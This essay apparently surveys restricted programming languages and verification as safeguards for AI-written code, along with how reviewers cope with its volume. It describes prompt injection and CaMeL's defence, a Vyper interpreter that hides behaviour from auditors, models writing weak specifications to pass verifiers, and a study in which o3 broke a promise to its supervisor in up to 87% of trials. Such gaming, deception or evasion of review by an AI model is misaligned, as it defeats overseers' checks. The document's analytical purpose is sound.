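| Renting computers in one region | Unrestricted search | 1.7 times the savings |
| Renting computers in several regions | Unrestricted search | About 7% less saved |
| Dropping items from a cache (32 cases) | Nine existing policies | Best in 2 cases, in the top three in 13 |
| Moving data into fast memory | One existing policy | 14% better on one program, about equal on three others |

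When the job could also move between regions, Vulcan's interface required the policy to decide whether to move before it compared the possible destinations, so it couldn't decide to move because one region looked especially good. The 14% gain in the memory task was on the same program the researchers had used to tune the policy. When they tuned a policy on a different program, it did 4% worse on that program than the existing policy.

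The cache and memory tests show that a model can write competitive policies in a tiny language, but they had no unrestricted search to compare with. For the cache, the developers wrote 74 lines of set-up code, used it for all 32 cases, and paid only $272 in model fees.

### The language or the interface

Vulcan restricts the model through Anvil, which limits the constructs it can use, and through an interface that limits what its function receives and returns. Dwivedula and colleagues never ran the model with the same interface and ordinary C++, so no result isolates Anvil's effect. When they removed the statistics library, the scheduler for a single region saved less than half as much, while the cache policies became only slightly worse.

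Vulcan's interface would probably have prevented both faults from the unrestricted experiments in any language. The policies that altered counters had access to the simulator's internal data, which the interface hides. The false memory figures came from policies that did their own bookkeeping, which Vulcan leaves to its library. The very narrow interface also produced no memory faults, apparently without Anvil.

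Anvil helps most by making the double free impossible, even on a path that nobody has tested. A C++ function behind the same interface could still request memory and free it twice, and the tests had already missed that mistake once.

Anvil shares two omissions with Vyper, unbounded loops and recursion, but none of the reported faults was an endless loop or runaway recursion. A policy that never stopped would usually have failed its tests, so the experiments may understate the value of these rules. The restrictions that would have stopped the reported faults were mostly limits on authority. Omitting pointers also limits authority, because a function without pointers can't reach into the simulator's memory.

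### Safe programs that do the wrong thing

Siboni and colleagues proved properties of model-written programs without needing a new language. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short Python controllers for a simulated mill that rolls hot steel slabs thinner in several passes. The controllers ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that gave them only two mathematical libraries. An automated audit proved key safety properties for all 174 controllers and tested other properties.

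The best controller still stalled under conditions outside the range used in the search. No audited property required it to make progress. In 81 more ordinary tests, it also exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple handwritten controller. The audit covered the controller's commands but not the resulting forces.

A specification of the task itself would catch more errors. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents one kind for Ansible, a specialised language for setting up servers. The user describes the task in a formal language that resembles English and confirms the description is right, and a tool then compares the model's program with it. On 21 tasks, the tool verified 83% of correct programs and detected 92% of incorrect ones.

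Some of the mistakes in these Ansible programs were very small. To change a setting called `key`, a program has to find the line that begins with `key=`. Some programs searched for `key` alone, which also matches `keys`, so they could overwrite the wrong setting. A ban on loops or pointers wouldn't prevent this. But the researchers think proofs are easier in a specialised language, partly because many such languages can't express every possible computation and partly because a tool can use knowledge of the subject.

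### CaMeL and restricted Python

An Anvil program can only return a number, but an AI assistant may have to read email and send files. This exposes it to prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in an email or a web page and the model that reads it follows them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a defence from Google DeepMind that depends on a restricted language.

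Suppose you ask the assistant to find Bob's address in your last email and remind him about a meeting. One model sees only this request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Meeting tomorrow")
```

A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns an address. A custom interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from. Because `address` came from an email that a stranger could have written, the interpreter checks a policy before sending anything. The policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for all others. A malicious email could still make the second model return the wrong address, but it couldn't add a step to the plan.

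DeepMind's researchers chose Python because models already write it well, and their version keeps more of Python than Anvil keeps of C++. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that plans in this version are hard to check in advance because it still has exceptions and doesn't require programs to declare the types of their values. They propose replacing it with a smaller language that has bounded loops, simple function calls and types that record who may see each value, but they report no test of the proposal.

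One of their examples shows a limit of bounded loops. If a plan fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the requests can learn the number by counting them. A Vyper-style maximum of 100 rounds would guarantee that the loop stops, but the requests would still reveal any secret up to 100.

CaMeL's language restriction makes an authority restriction enforceable. In ordinary Python, a plan could load a networking library and send the message directly, bypassing `send_email` and its policy. The protection still depends on people writing good policies. Willison worries about this, and about users who see so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Policies can also be too strict. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test for AI assistants, and many of the failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally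 risky.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes another such system, which answers questions about medicines. Its model writes small Python programs to look up information. They can't contain `while` loops, classes or unnamed functions, and they can load only four standard libraries. The system rejects fewer than 1% of the programs, so the model seems to have little trouble following the rules, at least for short searches.

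But cutting down a large language leaves gaps. The system's list of banned constructs doesn't include ordinary functions, so a function could apparently still call itself forever, and the system also needs a time limit. Its designers also had to hide the real search tools behind stand-in objects, because a Python program can sometimes use one object to reach the rest of the system. Anvil avoids this problem because its designers started with almost nothing and added what they needed.

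Interpreters like CaMeL's enforce their rules while the program runs. As *LACUNA* (2026) points out, a script that breaks a rule halfway through may already have changed some files and not others. *LACUNA* proposes that a compiler check each of the model's actions before any part of it runs.

### Aver and code for auditors

Szymon Teżewski's Aver, the language built on "design by inconvenience", is closer to Vyper in spirit. In *A prompt is a request. A language is the law*, Teżewski expects models to write verbose code and people to review it, so Aver leaves out constructs that hide something from a reader. It has no exceptions, because they hide where a program may jump, and no variables whose value can change, because they hide what caused a result. It also has no closures, which are functions that keep using variables from the place where the function was created, because a reader who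 looks only at the call can't see everything that affects the result.

Aver also has no `if` and no loops. A small program looks like this:

```
fn discount(price: Int) -> Int
    match price > 100
        true -> price - 10
        false -> price

verify discount
    discount(150) => 140
    discount(50) => 50
```

Most of these omissions are notational restrictions. Vyper bans recursion and limits how many times a loop can repeat, while Aver bans loops and has programmers use recursion instead, without a limit, so an Aver program can run forever.

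Aver's strongest protection is an added requirement that functions declare what they can access. A function that fetches a web page must declare `! [Http.get]` at the top, and so must every function that calls it. If a model adds a network request to `discount`, the program fails the check until the model changes the heading, where a reviewer can see it. According to Aver's README, a separate file can limit access to particular websites and folders. Together these rules form an authority restriction, and a reviewer can learn what a function can access without reading its body.

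The `verify` block contains examples that the function must satisfy, and the checker rejects most functions without side effects if they lack one. But the model usually writes the examples too, so they can be wrong. In the README's sample, a function that charges a customer's account rejects a charge of zero, but its `verify` block lists a charge of −1 as a success. A reviewer could notice this mistake more easily than in ordinary code, but the checker can't detect it.

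Aver can turn some general rules into theorems for a proof checker, and it tests others on a limited set of values. The software these checks rely on is less reassuring, because jasisz built the first tools in Rust with the AI models Claude and Codex and admits to being unable to verify everything the models wrote. Neither the essays nor the README reports whether models make fewer mistakes in Aver, so the case for it rests on argument so far.

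### Learning an unfamiliar language

Models have read an enormous amount of Python and almost no Aver. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, tested whether this matters by inventing a language for processing tables of data. Anka has one way to write each operation, and every step must give its result a new name:

```
STEP find_large:
    FILTER orders WHERE amount > 500 INTO large
STEP add_up:
    AGGREGATE large COMPUTE SUM(amount) AS total INTO answer
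```

The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had not been trained on Anka and had only a guide of about 100 lines in the prompt, but 99.9% of its programs followed the grammar. It completed 100% of the multi-step tasks in Anka and 60% in Python. The failed Python programs often reused a variable name, which overwrote earlier data, or put the steps in the wrong order.

The result is encouraging but uncertain. The category had only ten tasks, so the difference is four tasks. Python scored higher in the "hard" category, 100% to 90%. The overall scores, 95.8% for Anka and 91.2% for Python, match an average over only 80 of the 100 tasks and seem to leave out 20 that Al Mazrouei designed to trigger common errors. Haiku was already an old model when the paper appeared, and newer models may make fewer errors with variables.

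Anka also keeps a `while` loop, so the experiment doesn't test bounded loops. If Anka's design helped, the benefit came from its restrictions on notation. Telling the model to give every intermediate result a new name in Python might have the same benefit, but Al Mazrouei didn't try this.

Tests of existing specialised languages are much less encouraging. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 18 such languages, for tasks ranging from circuit design to theorem proving. On average, 31% of the programs passed the language's syntax checks and only 12% did what the task required. The choice of language explained 77% of the variation in success, and the choice of model only 8%. The models succeeded more than 40% of the time in two languages, one for circuits and one for games, but never in three others.

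These figures probably understate what current models can do. Zhou and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models because of cost and because companies keep changing them. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so it couldn't use error messages to fix its program. When the researchers gave models documentation and let them repair their programs, success rose by 16 percentage points on the five languages they tried. The languages are specialised, but most are not restricted in Vyper's sense. Models failed largely because they lacked knowledge of the subject, which they would also need when writing in Python.

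Anka was easy to learn because a short guide covered the whole language and the tasks needed no expert knowledge. A new restricted language for AI models could also be easy to learn if its designers kept it small.

### Solidity and Vyper

Zhou and colleagues chose Solidity to represent smart contracts and didn't test Vyper. Other researchers have made the same choice, so almost all the evidence on how models write contracts is about Solidity, the more permissive language.

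*SolBehave* (Delvecchio, Fantazzini et al., 2026) tested seven models that anyone can download, none of them among the strongest commercial ones. The researchers removed the function bodies from 250 Ethereum contracts and had the models rewrite them. After one round of automatic repair, between 26% and 93% of the contracts compiled, depending on the model. The functions that compiled were then run on many automatically generated inputs, and only 31% behaved like the original on all of them. Some differences may be harmless, because the researchers treated the original as the only correct answer.

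They also replayed each contract's real transactions. For six of the seven models, between 13% and 31% of the compiled contracts behaved differently from the originals. For the seventh, Gemma-4-31B, less than 3% did. A third test, using sequences of calls that followed the contract's intended use, found faults that the others missed.

The paper illustrates such a bug with a simple vault. The model's `withdraw` function doesn't check whether the customer has enough money, but the bug shows only after someone has called `initialize`, so a test of `withdraw` alone would pass. In the example, the subtraction then wraps around and corrupts the stored balance. The default checks in Vyper and newer versions of Solidity would prevent this.

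Older studies found similar results. In *Beyond Code Similarity*, Salzano, Scalabrino and colleagues (2025) found that 20% to 26% of the functions four models wrote without examples behaved like the originals. In *SolEval* (2025), the best model solved 26% of the tasks with ten attempts at each. The studies used different tasks, so these numbers can't show whether models are improving.

Some failures to compile have little to do with understanding. In *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a contract with sound logic may still fail because it needs a particular compiler or library version. Compiling is also a poor measure of quality. In *SmartEval* (2026), model-written contracts scored higher on average than contracts by experts, although 13% of those checked didn't compile.

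It is hard to predict how the same models would do in Vyper. Vyper looks like Python, which ought to help, but Zhou and colleagues found that resemblance to a familiar language poorly predicted success. Models did far better in Verilog, a language for digital circuits, than in Verilog-A, which looks much the same but describes analogue ones. They also mixed old and new versions of some languages. This could easily happen in Vyper, because a model that learned from contracts written before 2024 would leave out the `extcall` keyword that the compiler now requires. But the compiler would reject that mistake, and an agent could read the error message and correct it.

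Current agents can work in very strict languages when a tool reports their errors, as the agents that wrote Baek's proofs did. Strictness alone is therefore unlikely to stop the best models from writing Vyper, though the proofs don't establish how often they would succeed.

### Constrained decoding

A system can stop the model from writing an invalid program, instead of rejecting the program once it is finished. Models write one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for each token that would break the language's grammar, and scales up the others so that the probabilities still add up to one.

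Suppose a model is about to write a loop in a language without `while`. It assigns a probability of 60% to `while`, 30% to `for` and 10% to `if`. Constrained decoding removes `while` and rescales the others to 75% for `for` and 25% for `if`. If the model finishes the program, it will follow the grammar.

Neither Al Mazrouei nor Zhou and colleagues tested this method, but it could have helped only slightly in either case. In Anka, 99.9% of programs already followed the grammar, and the medical system rejected fewer than 1% of its model's programs.

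In *DSL-Bench*, 69% of programs failed the syntax checks, and 37% of the rest did what the task required. If constrained decoding made every program valid and the same share of them worked, the success rate would rise from 12% to 37%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a model that gets the syntax wrong is also likely to misunderstand the task. Many of the checks also went beyond grammar. A grammar can rule out `while`, but usually not calls to functions that don't exist.

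Constrained decoding can also force a model to continue with a plan that no longer makes sense. A model about to write a `while` loop has probably chosen an algorithm with no obvious maximum number of iterations. If the grammar allows only `for`, the model must supply a maximum, and the grammar will accept any number. A compiler that rejects the finished program at least gives the model an error message and a chance to choose a different algorithm.

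## Who reviews AI-written code

Vyper's designers put ease of reading before ease of writing, which makes sense only if somebody reads the code. Auditors usually read contracts that will hold customers' savings, but most software gets a lighter check. On sites such as GitHub, an author proposes a change in a pull request, colleagues comment on it, and someone merges it into the project's code. Researchers have used pull request records to study what happens when the author is an AI agent.

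### What human review relies on

Reviewers do better with small changes because people can keep only so much code in mind at once. AI agents don't seem to make changes larger. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that their pull requests changed negligibly fewer lines on average than people's. The difficulty is that there are more changes to review. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, and the growth isn't confined to AI companies. In a survey described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI wrote or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

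A reviewer also relies on an author who can explain what the code is for and take responsibility if it fails. A model can explain its code in seconds, but the explanation may be plausible without being the real reason for a choice, and a model has no job or reputation to lose. Responsibility therefore falls on whoever directed it. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects with rules on AI assistance generally allow it but require people to disclose it, stay involved and answer for the result.

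The person who directs an AI agent may also be the only one who reviews its code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that reviews of agents' pull requests were less independent than reviews of people's pull requests and involved less collaboration between people. A reviewer who asked the agent for the wrong thing is unlikely to notice that the code does it.

Shared conventions also help reviewers, because an unusual permission check stands out when a team writes all the others the same way. Models can follow conventions they have seen, but reviewers still raise concerns about the style of agents' code, as well as its documentation, testing and security. A restricted language could settle some questions of style before review, because the compiler would accept only one way of writing some things.

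But conventions also encourage trust, which can be misplaced when a model writes the code. Reviewers can take tidy code as a sign that a colleague was careful, but a model's code is tidy whether or not it is right. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) describes a 2023 example in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed a function for fetching a user's public key. The code was short and neat, but it opened `id_rsa`, the file that holds the private key. None of Vyper's omissions would have made that file name look suspicious. The paper also cites research suggesting that programmers who are unsure how to do a task are more likely to accept large blocks of code without careful checking.

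*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but did not scrutinise it differently. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that agents' pull requests were merged several times faster than people's. These findings are compatible because the first two cover only code that somebody reviewed.

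### How much of it people read

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human participation. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. Of the comments by people, about 65% reviewed the code directly, while 28% steered an agent, for example by telling it what to do next.

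Direct human review therefore made up only about 18% of all comments. That figure includes bare approvals such as "LGTM" (looks good to me), which don't show how much of the code the reviewer read. The people classifying the comments didn't count these approvals separately because they often disagreed about which comments qualified.

Even when a pull request has no recorded review, a developer may have read the code before opening the request. People's code often goes unreviewed too. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. The average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones without human review. The small gap between those merge rates suggests that agents mostly added to an existing problem.

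Comment counts also can't show how many faults reviewers missed. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known faults and see who found them.

About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to a figure the company published in October 2026. The source, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), presents the automation of AI research as partial. The figure measures how often the AI needed help, not how often people review its code. A person can steer an agent by asking it to try another approach, or contribute by writing one function, without reading the finished change. Someone might also carefully review a change that needed no steering. The figure could therefore fall as models improve, even if people reviewed as much code as before.

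### The arithmetic of reading

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour and a company's models write 20,000 new lines a day. Reviewing one day's code takes 50 to 100 hours. If nobody can concentrate on unfamiliar code for more than five hours a day, the company needs 10 to 20 full-time reviewers who do no other work.

A language that halved the time per line would reduce this to 25 to 50 hours, or five to ten people. Doubling the output once would cancel that saving, and an eightfold increase is three doublings.

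Notational restrictions can also make programs longer. Without modifiers, for example, a Vyper author has to repeat each ownership check in full. If programs grew by a quarter, the reviewers would have 25,000 lines to read, which would take 31 to 63 hours even at double speed. Reviewers who skimmed the repeated checks might miss a copy with a mistake in it.

A restriction that lets people skip code could save far more time. In Aver, a function must declare in its heading what it can access. If only 5% of the new lines were in functions that could reach money, files or the network, people could read those 1,000 lines in 2.5 to 5 hours. Reading only those lines would miss some errors, because a function without such access can still calculate the wrong amount for another function to pay.

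### AI reviewers

A model can read 20,000 lines in minutes, so a company could have one model review code written by another. Models can also act on review comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites one system that carried out up to 31% of reviewers' comments and another that developers at Google used to address 7.5% of theirs. If a restricted language made review by models more reliable, it wouldn't matter much that people had stopped reading the code.

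Restricted code helps automatic checkers, because bounded loops and the lack of inheritance simplify proofs. Models benefit from these checkers, as they did when repairing rejected eBPF programs.

The evidence that restricted code helps a model that only reads it is much weaker. The AI model that examined Yearn's pool needed a hint to find the fatal subtraction, even though the code was in Vyper. That was one conversation about one contract, with no Solidity version for comparison. A model might even review Vyper worse than Solidity, because its training data contains less Vyper.

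A fair test would use the same contracts in both languages, with the same faults planted in each, and count the faults a model found and the false alarms it raised. No published experiment seems to have done this. The test should also vary the reviewer, because a model that misunderstood a request when writing the code may misunderstand it again when reviewing it, and a different model trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

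### Reading only the specification

Another proposal is that people should stop reading code and read only a specification. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which people write no code at all. A complete function for finding the largest number in a list could look like this:

```
func largest(numbers: seq<int>) -> answer: int
requires |numbers| >= 1:
    answer in numbers
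    for n in numbers:
        n <= answer
```

The function receives a list with at least one number. Its result, `answer`, must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. The specification doesn't include a method for finding it. An ordinary program translates the specification into statements in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. An AI model then writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them. The system also rejects any solution that contains an escape hatch such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof.

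Djinnlang adds a rule that most specification languages lack. If q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the specification for input x, the model must prove, for every permitted input, that

q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂) together imply o₁ = o₂.

The specification allows only one answer, and the model must also prove that an answer exists. Without the line `answer in numbers`, the results 7, 8 and 1,000 would all qualify for the list [3, 7], so Djinnlang would reject the specification. With the line in place, the model can choose how to calculate the result but cannot change it. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people almost never need to read the code.

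Reviewers would still have to read the specification, which isn't always much shorter than the code. Henniger and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra implement the same three specifications and then make the programs faster. GPT-6 Astra also implemented Djinnlang's own translator. The table gives the line counts, excluding proofs.

| Program | Specification | Claude's code, first and faster versions | GPT's code, first and faster versions |
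|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303, 448 | 76, 197 |
| File compressor | 81 | 448, 545 | 72, 210 |
| Virtual machine | 166 | 257, 1,440 | 187, 359 |
| Djinnlang's translator | 4,088 | not tested | 4,715 |

The three small specifications have 317 lines in total. Claude's faster versions have 2,433, nearly eight times as many, but GPT's first versions have only 335. At the ratio for Claude's versions, the company with 20,000 new lines a day would have about 2,600 lines of specification to read, which takes 6.5 to 13 hours. At the translator's ratio, it would have about 17,300, which takes 43 to 87 hours. Henniger and colleagues didn't try to keep the translator's specification short, but the specification for a large business system may not be short either.

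Each line may also take longer to read. Djinnlang looks like ordinary code, but its lines are statements that all hold at once, whatever their order. An `if` without an `else` leaves the result open when its condition is false, rather than meaning "otherwise do nothing". Henniger and colleagues chose the familiar look to help readers who don't know formal logic, and they admit that it can mislead. Vyper's designers would probably have objected to that choice.

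The specification also sets no limit on running time. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's faster solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT's took 47.8 seconds, although both had passed every proof. Djinnlang normally requires a proof that a program stops, but that proof doesn't provide a static bound on running time. Henniger and colleagues plan to let authors specify one.

The models completed every required proof for all three programs. Claude took over six hours and $236 at list prices to write and prove the compressor. GPT took 23 minutes and $9, but its version crashed on the large test files. Such costs make more sense for software that many people will depend on for years than for a script someone will run once.

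### Proving a few chosen properties

Writing a full specification is a lot of work, so some researchers ask people only to choose what a program must never do. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In that scheme, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof without trusting the supplier.

Kamran and colleagues applied this to AI-written code. The user picks a safety property from a list once and can reuse it for any number of programs. All file access goes through a few functions, each with conditions that the model must prove are met before calling it. In their single case study, GPT-4 had to add a file name to the folder `/home/user/documents/`. The ordinary Python version would accept `../../../etc/passwd`, which leads to a system file outside the user's documents because each `..` moves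 up one folder. The Dafny version passed the verifier on the first attempt.

It passed because the model put the condition in the heading of its function, which requires callers to supply a safe name. That is legitimate, but if the name comes from a stranger on the internet, someone still has to write code that checks it. Kamran and colleagues also translated the safety properties into formal conditions by hand, and a mistake there would have produced a valid proof of the wrong property. They checked that the conditions didn't contradict one another, because a function with contradictory conditions can never run, and Dafny will then accept any claim about what it does.

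*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes something similar for agents that use tools. The agent writes a complete plan, and a verifier checks it against a policy before the first step runs. A policy might forbid sending the contents of a user's emails outside the company. Like Willison, Meijer expects that users who have to approve every step will stop reading the requests.

### Who checks the specification

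All these designs can prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to decide whether the specification is what people wanted. Suppose the author had typed `n >= answer` instead of `n <= answer` in the `largest` function above. The specification would still allow exactly one answer for every list, so it would pass Djinnlang's rule. The model would write a function called `largest` that returns the smallest number, and prove that it meets the specification.

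Henniger and colleagues recommend that people writing specifications state the same intention in several ways. If the specification contained both the wrong line and the right one, no answer would exist for [3, 7], and the proof would fail. Proofs exposed four real mistakes this way while the researchers were drafting the translator's specification. But repetition catches only mistakes that conflict with something else in the specification, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem. Models wrote the specifications for their three test programs. The researchers read those specifications carefully to check them, and also ran 109 tests against the finished programs.

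Meijer's article shows how easily a specification can leave something out. A user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the agent's plan deletes every text file in the folder (`*.txt`). The plan is correct if the specification only requires the two files to be gone afterwards. The plan's own description would also mislead a reviewer who relied on it, because it mentions only `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`.

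Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. The deletion tool must guarantee that it leaves alone any file that doesn't match the pattern it receives. The plan would still pass, because the article adds this condition only to the tool and every text file matches `*.txt`. Meijer concludes that the verifier would reject the plan, but that would require a second condition, that the whole plan must leave every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` unchanged. If an expert can overlook this in an example about two files, users can't be expected to notice such gaps every time.

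A model that writes its own specification can also pass the verifier by specifying almost nothing. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on writing Dafny programs and specifications for 11 programming problems. The best model passed the verifier on ten, but because the specifications could be too weak, the researchers also ran the programs on outside tests. In one example, the program must count the numbers in a range that make a formula divisible by d. A specification that required only a result of zero or more would accept a program that always returned zero. Djinnlang would reject that specification because it also allows one, two and every larger number.

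Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, saw a related tendency when Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten Python functions into a language for proofs. When the conditions on a function's result became complex, the model defaulted to the simplest specification. The test was small and the model is no longer current, but models still have an incentive to simplify specifications if they are judged only on whether the verifier accepts the program.

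The person who requested the code might find a more readable specification easier to check. *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI* (Meijer, 2025) describes Universalis, a small language for models to write and experts in fields other than programming to read. Its formulas are written inside ordinary sentences, as in "Alice made a profit of $[@D is (@S-@B)]". Conditions on the inputs and results use the same notation, so a reader who can follow a spreadsheet formula has only one language to learn. Meijer reports no test of whether such readers catch more mistakes, and they would have to read the formulas as well as the sentences, because the two might disagree.

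A specification is worth studying closely if many programs share it. A company could spend a week on the rule that agents must leave unnamed files alone, then apply it to every plan its agents write. But the rule that a withdrawal must pay the customer and not the treasury applies to only one program, and someone who knows what that program is for has to check the rule.

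## Authors who work around a restriction

An author may leave something out of a specification by mistake, because the omission makes it easiest to satisfy, or to hide a theft. A compiler can't distinguish these cases, so how much a restricted language helps depends partly on what the author wants.

A careless author wants to write a good program but makes mistakes. A score-seeking author wants a high score, such as a pass on every test, and works around rules that get in the way. A malicious author wants to do harm and writes code that looks harmless so that it passes review. When a model writes the code, the malice could come from the person instructing it, from an attacker who hides instructions in something it reads, or from the model itself.

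### How far Vyper's promises reach

According to Vyper's current documentation, developers can't introduce dangerous patterns by accident, even if they are in a hurry or new to blockchains. This holds for endless loops, which nobody can write in Vyper, but less well for features that let developers bypass a safety check. The developer who wrote Yearn's pool chose unchecked subtraction deliberately but didn't intend the danger it created.

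The promise doesn't cover score-seeking authors, who work around restrictions deliberately. A score-seeking author uses an unchecked operation if it makes a test pass. Such an author doesn't want to make the program dangerous, but has no particular reason to keep it safe.

Vyper's older aim was to make misleading code as hard as possible to write, and its examples include an overloaded function that steals the user's funds. That aim covers malicious authors, although it makes misleading code hard to write, not impossible. It covers score-seeking authors only when their score depends on what a reader thinks of the code. A model scored by automatic tests doesn't need to mislead anyone, and a readable language won't stop it from writing a program that passes the tests and does nothing else.

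### Keeping the letter and missing the purpose

Some rules achieve their purpose whenever a program obeys them. A program that has no pointers and can't request memory can't free the same memory twice, whatever its author intended. Other rules can be obeyed without achieving their purpose, because the compiler can't check for it. Vyper requires every loop to have a maximum number of rounds, for example, but a maximum of a trillion satisfies the compiler without usefully limiting the loop.

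The simplest way around a restriction is an escape hatch. A Vyper author who wants inline assembly can compile a program written in another language and deploy it with `raw_create`. The Vyper file then contains that program as a long string of bytes instead of source code.

An author can also rebuild an omitted construct from permitted ones. The function below has one loop, with a maximum of 1,000 rounds, and no recursion or escape hatches:

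```
struct Step:
    action: uint256
    value: uint256

steps: HashMap[uint256, Step]

@internal
def run(start: uint256) -> uint256:
    total: uint256 = start
    row: uint256 = 0
    for i: uint256 in range(1000):
        line: Step = self.steps[row]
        row += 1
        if line.action == 0:                    # stop
            break
        elif line.action == 1:                  # add
            total += line.value
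        elif line.action == 2:                  # subtract
            total -= line.value
        elif line.action == 3 and total > 0:    # go to another row
            row = line.value
    return total
```

The function is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions stored as data. If row 0 of the table is "subtract 10" and row 1 is "stop", a price of 100 becomes 90. If someone changes row 0 to "add 10", the discount becomes a surcharge without any edit to the source code. On Ethereum, a contract's code is normally permanent but its data isn't, so someone could change the table after an audit.

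The table can also contain a loop that the compiler can't detect. Suppose row 0 subtracts 1 and row 1 goes back to row 0. Starting from 5, the program counts down to zero and stops after 11 rounds. Starting from 600, it would need 1,201 rounds, so the loop in the source code ends first and the function returns 100. The static bound still holds for each call, but if the author saves `row` and `total` between transactions, the program in the table can continue for as long as someone keeps calling the function.

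Felleisen's test for whether a construct is eliminable excludes this kind of rewriting, because a translation has to leave the rest of the program in place and an interpreter replaces all of it. The new program obeys Vyper's rules, but a reviewer who reads every line learns almost nothing about what it will do. A ban on storing settings as data would go too far, since many legitimate contracts store a fee or a price limit this way. The problem starts when the data determines which operation comes next, and a rule that separates the two cases is hard to write.

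Authors who have to supply a specification can choose a weak one. For a withdrawal function, it might require only that the customer's recorded balance is zero afterwards. A function that sends the money to the treasury would pass. A careless author might forget to mention the payment, a score-seeking author might leave it out because the shorter statement is easier to prove, and a malicious author might leave it out to hide the theft. All three would submit the same text, so a reviewer couldn't infer the motive from it. Djinnlang's rule that a specification must allow only one answer would make the author state who receives the money. A thief could still name the treasury, but the theft would then be visible in the specification, which is the part people read.

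Names and comments can also mislead, since the compiler doesn't check whether they are accurate. If the author stores the treasury's address in a variable called `customer`, the line `send(customer, amount)` is ordinary Vyper, but anyone who reads only that line will think the money goes to the customer. A verifier would detect the mismatch if the specification defines the customer as the account that called the function.

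### How AI authors differ from people

Human programmers do all of these things too. They switch off warnings before a deadline, and when a manager wants a higher percentage of tested lines, they write tests that run the code without checking the result.

AI differs from a human programmer partly in scale, because a model's bad habit can turn up in the code of every company that uses the model, not just in one person's code. A model can also submit a hundred versions of a program to the compiler in an afternoon, which gives it many more chances to find a gap in the rules. But once someone has recognised a model's habit, they can search for it everywhere.

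A model that works around a restriction also faces fewer social consequences than a human programmer would. It has no job or reputation to lose, and it often starts its next task with no record of the last one. The company that developed it can retrain it, but only after someone notices the problem.

Training for scores may matter most. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If a workaround scores as well as an honest solution, training reinforces it, even though nobody intended the model to cheat. Companies also pay people for results, but a bonus doesn't change an employee's habits directly, as training changes a model's behaviour.

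### Evidence from training

It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do what people want, because the code is the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models had learned about their grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and style guides. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary `for` loops. They trained one copy of a model on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the basic measure is

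R(grader wants them, users don't) − R(users want them, grader doesn't).

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests. One of those two has the model work through programming exercises as an agent, which is the setting that most resembles everyday AI coding.

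Another experiment is closer to the question of restrictions. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its word and completing the task. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
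|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

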